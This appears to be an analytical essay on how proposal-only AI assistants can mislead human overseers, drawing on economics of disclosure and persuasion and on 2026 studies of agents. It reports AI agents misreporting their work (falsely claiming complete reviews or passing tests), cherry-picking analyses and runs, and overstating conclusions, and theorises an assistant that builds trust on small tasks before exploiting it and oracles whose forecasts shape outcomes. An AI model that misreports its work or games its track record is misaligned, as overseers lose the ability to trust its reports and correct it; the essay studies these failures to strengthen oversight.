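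The study was also too small to establish that the arrangement mattered. If the true difference was about eight points, as observed, researchers would need about 450 decisions on unsafe requests for each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need more if each person made several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

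## Selective reporting

Selective reporting means disclosing some relevant findings and leaving out others in a way that changes the conclusion. Framing can sway an engineer who has all the facts, but an assistant that reports selectively can mislead her even with the plainest wording.

Suppose the assistant tests a restart of the payment server ten times on a copy of the shop before proposing it. The checkout page speeds up every time, but two of the trials lose a few orders. If the assistant tells the engineer only that the restart fixed the page in all ten trials, that is an omission, because the statement is true but leaves out the lost orders. If it adds that it checked last night's backup, but its record shows that it never opened the backup, that is an overclaim, a report of work it did not do. If it gives an average recovery time that nobody measured, that is fabrication, the invention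 of a result.

Honest summaries leave things out too. The engineer does not want to read ten log files, and she would lose nothing if the report omitted the exact memory readings. One test of whether an omission is misleading is whether she might have decided differently had she known what was missing. She might well have refused a restart that loses orders. This test does not depend on why the assistant left something out, so a careless omission can also be selective reporting. In the earlier formula, all of these except the honest summary reduce *r*, the share of examined proposals in which she could have caught a bad one.

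### When withholding works

An engineer who suspects that reports are incomplete can treat silence as a bad sign. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that when buyers do this, sellers will in some conditions disclose all their evidence. The argument also applies to proposals.

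Suppose a test gives each proposed change a score from 1 (harmful) to 5 (excellent), and all five scores are equally likely. The assistant wants the engineer to think well of its proposal. It can show her the score or say nothing, but it cannot show her a false score. She knows that it has run the test. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If she assumed that an unreported score was average, which is 3, the assistant would show her every 4 and 5.
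2. Silence would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3. These average 2, so the assistant would do better to show her a 3.
3. Silence would then mean a 1 or a 2. These average 1.5, so it would show her a 2 as well.
4. Only a 1 is left. She reads silence as a 1, and the assistant gains nothing by withholding it.

Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on her knowing that the evidence exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyses what happens when she doesn't know, for example because the test may have crashed or the assistant may not have had time to run it. An assistant with a bad score can then withhold it and pass for one with no score.

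Suppose a score exists for only half of the proposals. Out of 100 proposals, 50 have no score, and their true quality averages 3. The other 50 have scores, ten of each. If the assistant withholds every 1 and 2, it is silent about 70 proposals, and their average quality is

(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.57.

Neither the assistant nor the engineer has a reason to change their behaviour. The assistant gains by hiding a 1 or a 2 and would lose by hiding anything higher, and the engineer's average of 2.57 is correct. The assistant can therefore keep withholding bad scores even though she understands exactly what it is doing.

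Suppose she accepts any change that she expects to score at least 2.5. She will approve all 70 proposals without a reported score, including 20 that she would have refused if she had seen their scores. She could refuse all 70, but she would lose the 50 for which the assistant had nothing to hide.

She is better off when more proposals have scores. If 90% had one, she would assume that a proposal with no reported score was worth about 1.7, and the assistant would withhold only the 1s. If the company made the test compulsory and could confirm that it had run, she would treat any missing score as a 1, and the assistant would gain nothing by withholding.

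In these models, the assistant wants approval and stays silent strategically. If an assistant leaves things out carelessly, its silence may be weak evidence about the missing result. The assistant in these models also cannot lie, which is a generous assumption about current AI agents.

### Choosing among analyses

A true result can mislead the engineer if she does not know how many others the assistant looked at. Suppose it adds memory to half of the servers for a week, then compares the two halves on five measures: average loading time, the slowest loading times, error messages, abandoned baskets and sales. By a common standard, a difference is "significant" if luck alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. If the extra memory does nothing, each comparison still has a 5% chance of looking like a success. If the five are independent, the chance of at least one false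 success is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The assistant could then report, truthfully, that the extra memory significantly reduced abandoned baskets. The chance that luck alone produces at least one significant result rises from 5% with one measure to 46% with 12 independent measures. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for AI research agents, includes a task in which a supervisor wants to report one significant result and suppress 11 others. The result has a p-value of 0.031, meaning that luck alone would produce one at least as strong 3.1% of the time. In 12 independent attempts, luck would produce at least one such result about 31% of the time. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the 12 comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0042, so the result no longer counts as significant.

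*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists several other choices that can have the same effect, including removing runs for reasons thought up afterwards. A separate problem is that the assistant may also choose which tests to run.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of 18 outcomes, and asked AI agents running on four models for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%. A single test chosen in advance would have produced a significant result about 5% of the time. Testing each of the 18 outcomes once would have produced at least one about 60% of the time if the tests were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests,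 but the agents could run more than 18 because they could also vary the participants included and the statistical model.

Being asked for a compelling finding gave the agents a reason to search this way. The prompt also encouraged them to discuss how exploratory the finding was, so a careful reader might have discounted the result, but an engineer with a hundred reports to read might not.

She might also find nothing wrong if she checked the analysis in the report. In another experiment, GPT-6 Luna used real data on fast-food restaurants to estimate how a rise in the minimum wage affected employment. Gunsilius and colleagues ran it on about 3,000 random samples of the restaurants, and AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of its analyses methodologically sound. Yet it chose each of the main ways to measure employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result, which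 made the evidence look stronger than it was.

An agent's own account of its search may not help much either. When GPT-6 Luna studied immigration and support for welfare, it called its search a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision" in its log. It then chose one of six outcomes because that outcome had "the clearest negative estimate". In reruns on samples of the data, it picked that analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was at least as strong as the original.

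Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved better with the restaurant data. When asked for the most statistically compelling result, it declined, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Its choice of analysis did not noticeably depend on the result. But the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so its good conduct on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

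Agents can also repeat the same experiment and report the best attempt. If ten identical runs differ only by luck, the best will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents could discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of that technique's gains. According to a summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents made many nearly identical runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they knew they were doing this. Without the improper selection, little of their claimed improvement remained.

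Agents do not always report selectively. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the raw logs and all the code behind two research papers written by agents. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to make a conclusion more compelling. Two papers are too few to show that selective reporting is rare, but they show that agents can avoid it.

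### Reports of work that was not done

The best evidence on overclaiming comes from OverclaimBench, a test from September 2026. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks, each involving a review of 100 to 519 files. The agents had to audit a billing service's security, review a company's infrastructure settings, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next few weeks of work. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

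The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and did not encourage them to exaggerate. Each proprietary model could process all the files for a task at once, so it did not have to skip any. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a file as "touched" if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's record. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. The researchers count the first two groups as misleading, which together make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

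| Type of review | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed to be complete | 409 | 58.2% |

These figures also show that claims of completeness were unreliable. If all 366 reviews that touched every file claimed to be complete, 409 of the 775 claims (53%) were false. If some did not, the share was higher.

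Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of reviews that touched every file. The agents missed defects because they had not read the files containing them, not because they made a false claim, and agents that admitted a gap missed even more. But a false claim of completeness gives an engineer a reason to stop looking when an admitted gap would have shown that more review was needed.

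The measure compares the agent's final report with the record of what the agent read, so an overseer, who cannot observe motives, can use it without deciding what the agent intended. If the agent claims to have reviewed all 221 files and the record shows only 180, it overclaimed, whether it meant to deceive, lost track of its work, or wrote the kind of sentence that usually ends a review. An agent that skipped files and correctly declared the service ready for release could still have overclaimed. The method does involve some judgement about what each report claims, because an AI model classified the wording. The measure does not explain why agents overclaim, though one suspected cause is training that rewards looking successful.

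Getting agents to do more of the work helps only partly. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to delegate to other agents or forbade it. Delegation reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, so an engineer could rely even less on an agent to admit a gap. Overall, misleading reviews fell from 46% of runs to about 31%.

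The rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and spread the evidence over many files, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. Several of the companies have since released newer models. However, the standard was too lenient in one respect, because 17.8% of the reviews that touched every file read less than half of the lines. Reviewing files needs no write access, so the basic finding also applies to the strict case.

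Records of everyday use suggest that the problem also occurs outside evaluations. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions with coding agents for moments when developers corrected the agent or complained, and found 16,118 such episodes. In about 3,600 of them (22.6%), the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that tests had passed when they had not. At most about 18% of sessions therefore contained such a misreport.

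The number of false self-reports could be higher, because Tang and colleagues could count only those that a developer noticed and mentioned. False self-reports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but this does not mean that they became more common, because episodes of all kinds became rarer over that period. When the researchers analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately, neither group's increase in share was statistically clear.

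### Misplaced numbers and overstated conclusions

Some reports mislead by presenting a recorded number as a measure of something else, which does not fit neatly into omission, overclaiming or fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 papers that AI agents had written on open scientific problems. After the researchers excluded settings and extraction errors, the agents' files supported 158 of the remaining 211 numbers. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files but described something else, and six had no source there. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, the share of unsupported numbers that appeared in the files was about 81%.

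One paper, for example, reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the score came from the method it was meant to improve on. Another reported an overhead of 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken. The server assistant might similarly report one server's recovery time as another's. The engineer could search the logs, find the number and feel reassured. In the labelled samples, a simple search like this accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

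Misattribution is less serious than fabrication, and even the six numbers without a source might have come from earlier papers or from calculations that the agent did not save. The misattributions may not have been selective either, since the labels record only where each number came from, not whether the mistake helped the agent's case. The AI judge that assessed the papers recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks, but mismatches between the paper and the code in 52%. In this sample, the agents seem to have been careless more often than they slanted the results. Even so, an engineer who approves a change because of a misattributed number has not made an informed decision.

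Agents also state conclusions more simply than their sources allow. Suppose the company's records show that somebody added memory to a server seven times. This helped four times, made no difference twice and caused a crash once. An assistant might conclude that "adding memory speeds up the checkout page" and cite all seven records. The citations are real and most support the claim, but the engineer does not learn about the crash.

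Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They tested seven systems that write research reports, using questions from four existing datasets. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the report's cited documents for support, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with a score of 3 or more meaning that it was materially overstated. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every dataset, and Gemini Deep Research materially overstated 85% to 93%.

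The exact rates depend on where the judge drew the line between a fair summary and an overstated one, and people might draw it elsewhere. But the large differences between systems show that a short conclusion does not require this much exaggeration. Failing to read the sources doesn't fully explain it either, because GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and was still one of the two systems that smoothed the least.

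### Selective reporting by people

People did all of this long before AI agents existed, and the best-known measurement comes from medicine. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the trials that drug companies had registered with the FDA, the US drug regulator, to what medical journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive.

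Unpublished trials explain about half of the gap, and misleading presentation explains the rest. Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 never appeared in a journal, and neither did one positive trial. If the articles on the other 51 trials had agreed with the FDA, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. The actual figure was 94% because the articles presented 11 more trials as positive, although the FDA had not considered them positive.

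The bias also affects later work that relies on the journals. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that reviews of published studies often combine results from an already selective record, and that AI systems for science largely learn from the same record. An assistant could therefore summarise the literature faithfully and still give the engineer a distorted picture.

The comparison with AI agents is strongest on what the decision-maker can know. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the companies had registered them with the FDA. The regulator therefore knew which evidence existed, as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. A doctor who relied on journals could not tell an unpublished trial from one that was never run, which is the position Dye describes. An engineer who sees only the assistant's report is in much the same position.

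Selective reporting can mislead people whether or not anyone intends it to. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but doctors were misinformed either way.

The comparison is weaker for motive and for the time and money involved. Drug companies profit from positive results, whereas an assistant may have no stake in whether the engineer adds memory. A trial can take years and cost millions, which limits how many a company can run and hide. An agent can try 30 analyses in an afternoon, so it has far more results to choose from, but it usually leaves a record of what it ran. A company that uses an agent, keeps these records and checks the agent's reports against them is in a position more like the FDA's than the doctor's.

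## Which tests are run and how a track record builds up

A company that keeps full records can catch its assistant hiding a test result, but the records don't show what would have happened in tests the assistant never ran. Suppose the assistant tested a restart only at four in the morning, when the shop was almost empty. The engineer could check the report against every file and find it complete and accurate, but no log would show what the restart would do at noon.

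An assistant can influence what evidence exists by choosing the tests for a proposal. It also shapes its track record by choosing what to propose. People use this record, the observed results of past proposals, to decide how far to trust the assistant.

### A truthful test that wins approval

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow ask whether someone can sway a perfectly rational decision-maker just by choosing what to investigate. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation but must by law report its full outcome to the judge.

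The same numbers can be applied to servers. Suppose 30% of the changes the assistant might propose are safe, and neither it nor the engineer knows which. She approves a change if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. She therefore refuses every change if there is no test, but approves the 30 safe changes in every 100 if there is a perfect one.

An assistant that wants approval can do better with a worse test, one that clears every safe change and three sevenths of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 changes, this test clears all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The probability that a cleared change is safe is

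0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

which is just enough for the engineer. She approves 60% of the changes, although she knows that 70% are unsafe and that the assistant chose the test to win her approval. A trial at four in the morning might work like this, if it catches the faults that always appear and misses those that appear only under heavy traffic.

The trick works because the assistant loses nothing when a test fails, since the engineer would have refused the change anyway, and a passed test only has to convince her just enough to approve it. The engineer gains nothing from the test. If she refused everything, she would be right about 70 changes in 100. With the test, she is still right about 70, because she approves the 30 safe changes and refuses 40 of the 70 unsafe ones.

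She can protect herself somewhat by being stricter. The highest approval rate the assistant can reach is the share of safe changes divided by her threshold, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If she insisted on 90% confidence, she would approve about 33 changes in 100, and 30 of them would be safe. But if she thought 60% of the assistant's changes were safe before any testing, she would approve them untested at her old threshold of 50%, and the assistant would do best to run no test. A good reputation can therefore give an assistant less reason to produce evidence.

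The result depends on honest reporting. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines a sender who can sometimes replace the official result with a message of their choice, without the receiver knowing. If the assistant could do this more than about 43% of the time, a pass would not convince the engineer, and she would refuse every proposal. Checking reports against records is still worth doing, but it also makes the results of a badly chosen test more believable.

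### Testing until the evidence is good enough

An assistant could rarely design a test with exactly the right error rate, but *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that it may not need to. In the paper's model, an "informer", such as a drug company, pays for research a little at a time, and everyone sees the results. The informer can continue, apply for approval or give up at any point. It wants approval whether the drug is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one.

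If the informer can make only one request, it stops researching as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the evaluator to approve. It gives up if the evidence becomes so bad that more research isn't worth the expense. As the expense of research and the loss from delay approach zero, the informer does as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, just by choosing when to stop.

The evaluator does better if she can ask for more evidence, and better still if she can commit to a standard before the research starts. The table shows this for 100 proposed changes, 30 of them safe. The engineer's standards are invented, but the points at which the assistant gives up follow from the model if each trial is an equal burden on the assistant and delay has almost no downside.

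| What the engineer can do | She approves at | The assistant gives up at | Safe changes approved | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a single request | 50% | 5% | 28 | 28 | 2 |
| Keep asking for more evidence | 99% | 21% | 11 | Fewer than 1 | 19 |
| Commit to a standard in advance | 90% | 13% | 20 | 2 | 10 |

An engineer who can keep asking for more trials will hold out for near certainty, because the trials don't use her resources. The assistant expects this and abandons 19 safe changes early. If she commits to approving changes that are 90% likely to be safe, she lets through about two unsafe changes but gains nine safe ones. Henry and Ottaviani prove that committing to the best standard leaves both sides at least as well off as when she can keep asking. But she has to keep her word, and she will be tempted to ask for more evidence once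 a change reaches 90%.

Drug approval in the United States developed in roughly this direction. Companies could once start selling a drug whenever they liked. A 1938 law required them to submit safety data first, and amendments in 1962 gave the FDA more control over testing, so that it could set standards before research began.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that if research is expensive enough, society can be better off when the informer makes a single request, because a strict evaluator causes companies to abandon too many good drugs. This argument for leniency is weaker for a server assistant, which can often run another trial in minutes. An assistant may also decide what kind of evidence to gather, whereas their informer decides only how much, so the company's standard has to specify the test as well as the level of confidence, for instance by requiring a trial under noon traffic.

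### Outcomes that nobody observes

Once the engineer has approved some changes, she can judge the assistant by their results. But she sees no results for changes that she rejected or that the assistant never proposed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant will miss a hearing only by releasing them.

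D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system would make better decisions than its loan officers had made on past applications. D'Amour could check whether borrowers had repaid the loans that officers had approved but the system would have refused. This was impossible for applications that officers had refused but the system would have approved, because no loan had been made.

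Suppose the engineer approves 90 of the server assistant's proposals and refuses ten, and one of the approved changes causes a fault. If the assistant had acted alone, all 100 changes would have gone ahead, and anywhere from 1 to 11 could have caused faults. If the engineer's judgement is any good, the number is probably not near the bottom of that range.

A randomised trial can narrow the range. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some cases go to people with AI advice and others to people without it. This can measure how much the advice improves people's decisions. But it gives only upper and lower limits on how the AI would compare if it decided alone, which is what a company needs to know before it drops the approval step.

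The method also assumes that a decision has the same result whoever makes it. An engineer who types a command herself may wait for a quiet moment or correct a wrong server name, so some of the assistant's good record may be due to her.

The company can see from the refusals that ten results are missing. But if the assistant never proposes anything for some tasks, the company may not notice that those tasks are missing from the assistant's record.

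### A good record on easy tasks

Suppose the shop has 1,000 maintenance tasks a year, of which 800 are routine and 200 are difficult. The assistant's solutions fail 1% of the time on the routine tasks and 20% of the time on the difficult ones. The assistant proposes changes only for the routine tasks, and the engineer approves them all. She sees eight failures in 800 changes, a failure rate of 1%.

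The company is impressed and lets the assistant handle every task without approval. Its failure rate is now

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%.

That is 48 failures a year, 40 of them on difficult tasks, which never appeared in the record. The assistant hid nothing, and the 1% figure was correct for the tasks it covered.

Training that rewards either approval or caution could teach an assistant to avoid difficult tasks. An assistant that leaves the tasks it is bad at to the engineer is behaving well. The engineer might also have kept the difficult tasks for herself. Whatever the cause, the company makes a mistake when it uses the assistant's track record to judge how it would do on kinds of tasks the record doesn't cover.

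A flawless record is weak evidence of a very low failure rate unless it covers many cases. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 cases without a failure, so by the usual 95% standard, 300 clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000. Microsoft advises watching an agent for two to four weeks before automating a pattern, a period that could produce far fewer cases. With one restart a day, four clean weeks would rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

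This arithmetic is also valid only if the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Three hundred restarts of the same server during a quiet spring are weak evidence about how a restart would go during a sale.

### Permissions earned by record

People already adjust an AI agent's permissions informally based on its performance, and several recent proposals would make this a formal rule. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it made a mistake.

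AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes one of the most detailed systems for building a track record. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100, based on the accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency of its last 50 actions. A new agent can only read and list information. As its score rises, it can first make changes, with human approval for the risky ones, and later make changes while the system flags anomalies for review. Above 90, it can do anything, with checks only afterwards. To move up a level, an agent must keep its score above the threshold for all 50 actions, but it moves down at once if its safety score falls too low.

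The scheme is cautious in many ways, but it is vulnerable to the problem in the maintenance example. Each agent has a single score, so successful restarts could earn it access to the payment database. The first promotion depends on how well an agent reads and lists things, which is weak evidence of how well it will change them. Fifty actions is also a small sample. In the maintenance example, an assistant that takes only routine tasks has a 61% chance of 50 successes in a row, compared with 9% for one that takes every task. Even 50 straight successes rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

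AWS's scheme also counts operators' refusals. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70. This gives weight to human judgement, but it favours an agent that proposes only what operators will accept, and the cap rises if tired operators start approving everything. The scheme's best protection is the artificial cases it slips in, for which the correct behaviour is known. The company chooses these cases, so they can cover tasks that the agent avoids.

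*Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes an agent that can ask for more freedom. Alice, a fictional customer-support agent, meets a refund request that fits no rule, explains her reasoning and asks a supervisor for temporary permission to handle it. If similar cases keep going well, her permission can become wider. Alice therefore influences which cases enter her record. Her record also depends on how the company defines "going well". She sometimes gives refunds that please customers but depart from company policy, so a company that counted happy customers as successes would reward her for overspending.

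A company can limit the harm from a premature promotion by reversing it, but only if it notices that something has gone wrong. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that raises an agent's authority after three good readings in a row and cuts it when its score drops sharply. The rule reacted at once when performance collapsed suddenly, but when the researchers spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, it cut authority in only four cases. During these gradual declines, agents had more authority than their scores justified for an average of about 16 to 19 of the 20 steps. A rule that needed three readings to either raise or cut authority reduced this to about 10 steps.

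The agents were simulated, and the researchers did not calibrate the rule's settings to real agents. But gradual decline is a realistic worry for the shop, because traffic grows and software ages a little every week. The assistant could also take on slightly harder tasks each month without the change in any single month looking alarming.

### Good conduct in small matters

A track record can mislead the engineer about the assistant's aims as well as its ability. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only the other person's actions can show whether he is reliable. This gives people a reason to build a reputation by being accurate and useful, but in some situations it is then in their interest to "cash in" on it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that, in this line of research, early trust-building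 typically comes before exploitation, which destroys trust from then on.

The stakes of a proposal can change how an assistant behaves. Suppose an assistant's aims conflict with the company's. It could gain 1 unit of whatever it wants by getting a bad restart approved, but the engineer would find out and stop trusting it, and her trust is worth 50 units to it. It therefore proposes only good restarts. When it later has a chance to gain 100 units from a bad change to the payment database, it proposes that change.

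An assistant that shared the company's aims would have had the same record until that day. If the engineer initially thought a hostile assistant was as likely as one that shared the company's aims, she should still think so after 300 good restarts, because both would have behaved well. The restarts are evidence that the assistant can do restarts competently. They would be evidence about its aims only if a hostile assistant might have misbehaved, for instance because it was impatient or expected to get away with it.

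The fear of losing trust also deters the assistant only while it expects to need that trust. If the company announces that it will replace the assistant next month, her trust might be worth less than 1 unit to the assistant, and then even the restarts would no longer be safe.

This reasoning applies only to a system that has aims and plans ahead, and a clean record is not evidence that the assistant does either. But a system with no aims could show the same pattern if it happened to be good at restarts and bad at databases. Either way, the company would be wrong to give it control of the database because it had handled restarts well.

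### Keeping separate records

Keeping a separate record for each type of task and level of stakes is a simple way to fix much of the problem. In the maintenance example, the company would see 800 routine proposals with eight failures, and no difficult proposals. It could then let the assistant do the routine tasks alone and keep the approval step for the rest, so a good record on restarts would no longer count towards control of the database.

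Several proposed schemes tie autonomy to the type of task. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust to each skill rather than to the agent as a whole, so a sales agent might assess potential customers on its own but have much less freedom to negotiate contracts. Sensitive actions such as large refunds always need approval, and only a person can raise a trust level. *Soei* (2026) grants coding agents autonomy for one class of task at a time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would grant standing permissions to agents with good reputations, but only for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to reverse.

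Separate records help only if the categories are narrow enough. A "restarts" category could include easy restarts at night and difficult ones during a sale. If the assistant proposes only the easy ones, the 4.8% problem returns within the category. It also returns if the assistant can label its own proposals as routine. The company can reduce both problems by defining the categories itself and picking some tasks at random for the assistant to attempt. Counting successes may still be difficult when a forecast changes the outcome used to judge it.

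A record can also go out of date while the assistant stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to present conditions. In his example, a company has tested a trading agent under certain assumptions about market volatility. After a severe disruption, the test results remain valid but no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, so its authority shrinks, perhaps to making recommendations. The shop could likewise restore the approval step during big sales.

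Rare, high-stakes tasks are the hardest to handle because splitting the record leaves very few cases of each. If the shop moves its payment database to new hardware four times a year, collecting 300 cases would take 75 years. The company would replace the assistant's model many times before then, and each new model would need at least some fresh evidence.

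## Predictions that help make themselves true

A record of accurate forecasts is hard to interpret when people act on them, because a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. This can happen even with an oracle, the most limited kind of proposal-only system, which answers questions but makes no recommendations.

Suppose the shop's purchasing manager asks an oracle whether her packaging supplier will go bankrupt this month, and the oracle answers that it probably will. She cancels her orders, other customers who consult the same oracle cancel theirs, the bank refuses the supplier a loan, and the supplier fails. The forecast comes true, but the supplier might have survived without it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a respected system's forecast of bankruptcy destroys investors'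 confidence in a company.

### Why accuracy can reward influence

Developers can train a forecasting system by scoring its accuracy, for instance with squared error. If the system gives an event a 70% chance, the error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. When forecasts cannot affect events, a system gets the lowest average error by reporting its actual estimate of the probability.

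When forecasts can affect events, the system can also lower its error by making events easier to predict. A firm that is almost certain to fail is easier to forecast than one with an even chance of failing, so a forecast that ruins the firm can score better than one that leaves its survival uncertain.

This incentive arises only if the developer scores forecasts after people have acted on them. A system trained on old bankruptcies cannot improve its score this way, because those firms had already failed or survived. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) note in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that such a system answers as if its forecasts had no effect, even if they do. Its forecasts could still ruin a supplier, but only by accident.

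### More than one forecast can be right

Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event once people have read the forecast *p*. The forecast is consistent if

*f*(*p*) = *p*,

which means that it is still correct after people react to it. If *f* has no sudden jumps, at least one consistent forecast exists. The curve starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so it must meet the line *f*(*p*) = *p* somewhere.

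There may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Their formula works equally well for the supplier:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

| Published forecast | Chance of failure once people read it | Average squared error |
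|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all consistent, so an oracle could publish any of them and be right. But its choice helps determine whether the supplier fails, because failure is nine times as likely after a forecast of 90% as after one of 10%.

The lowest error in the table comes from forecasting certain failure, although the firm would then still have about a 5% chance of surviving. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never both consistent and the best-scoring one. For yes-or-no questions, they design scores that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a consistent one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They also show that this is impossible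 in general for questions with more than two outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explores a different remedy, zero-sum competition between several predictors.

An oracle can have many consistent forecasts to choose from. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the oracle's published forecast, but always stays between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. Over 100 steps, always forecasting 75% would raise the number by about 50, and always forecasting 25% would lower it by about 50. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong in either case.

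### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual oracle", which earns rewards only for answers that nobody sees. It works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question, and a random draw determines whether people will see the answer.
2. Usually they will. The oracle then gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.
3. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

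The oracle gets the highest reward by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Ruining the supplier cannot increase its reward, because it gets no reward for answers that people read.

Everitt and colleagues show why this works by drawing each cause as an arrow. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, and another from the state of the world to the reward. The oracle can therefore raise its reward by changing the world. This is what they mean by an incentive, and it doesn't require the oracle to have desires. The random draw removes one of the two arrows each time:

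| | Can the answer change the world? | Does the state of the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
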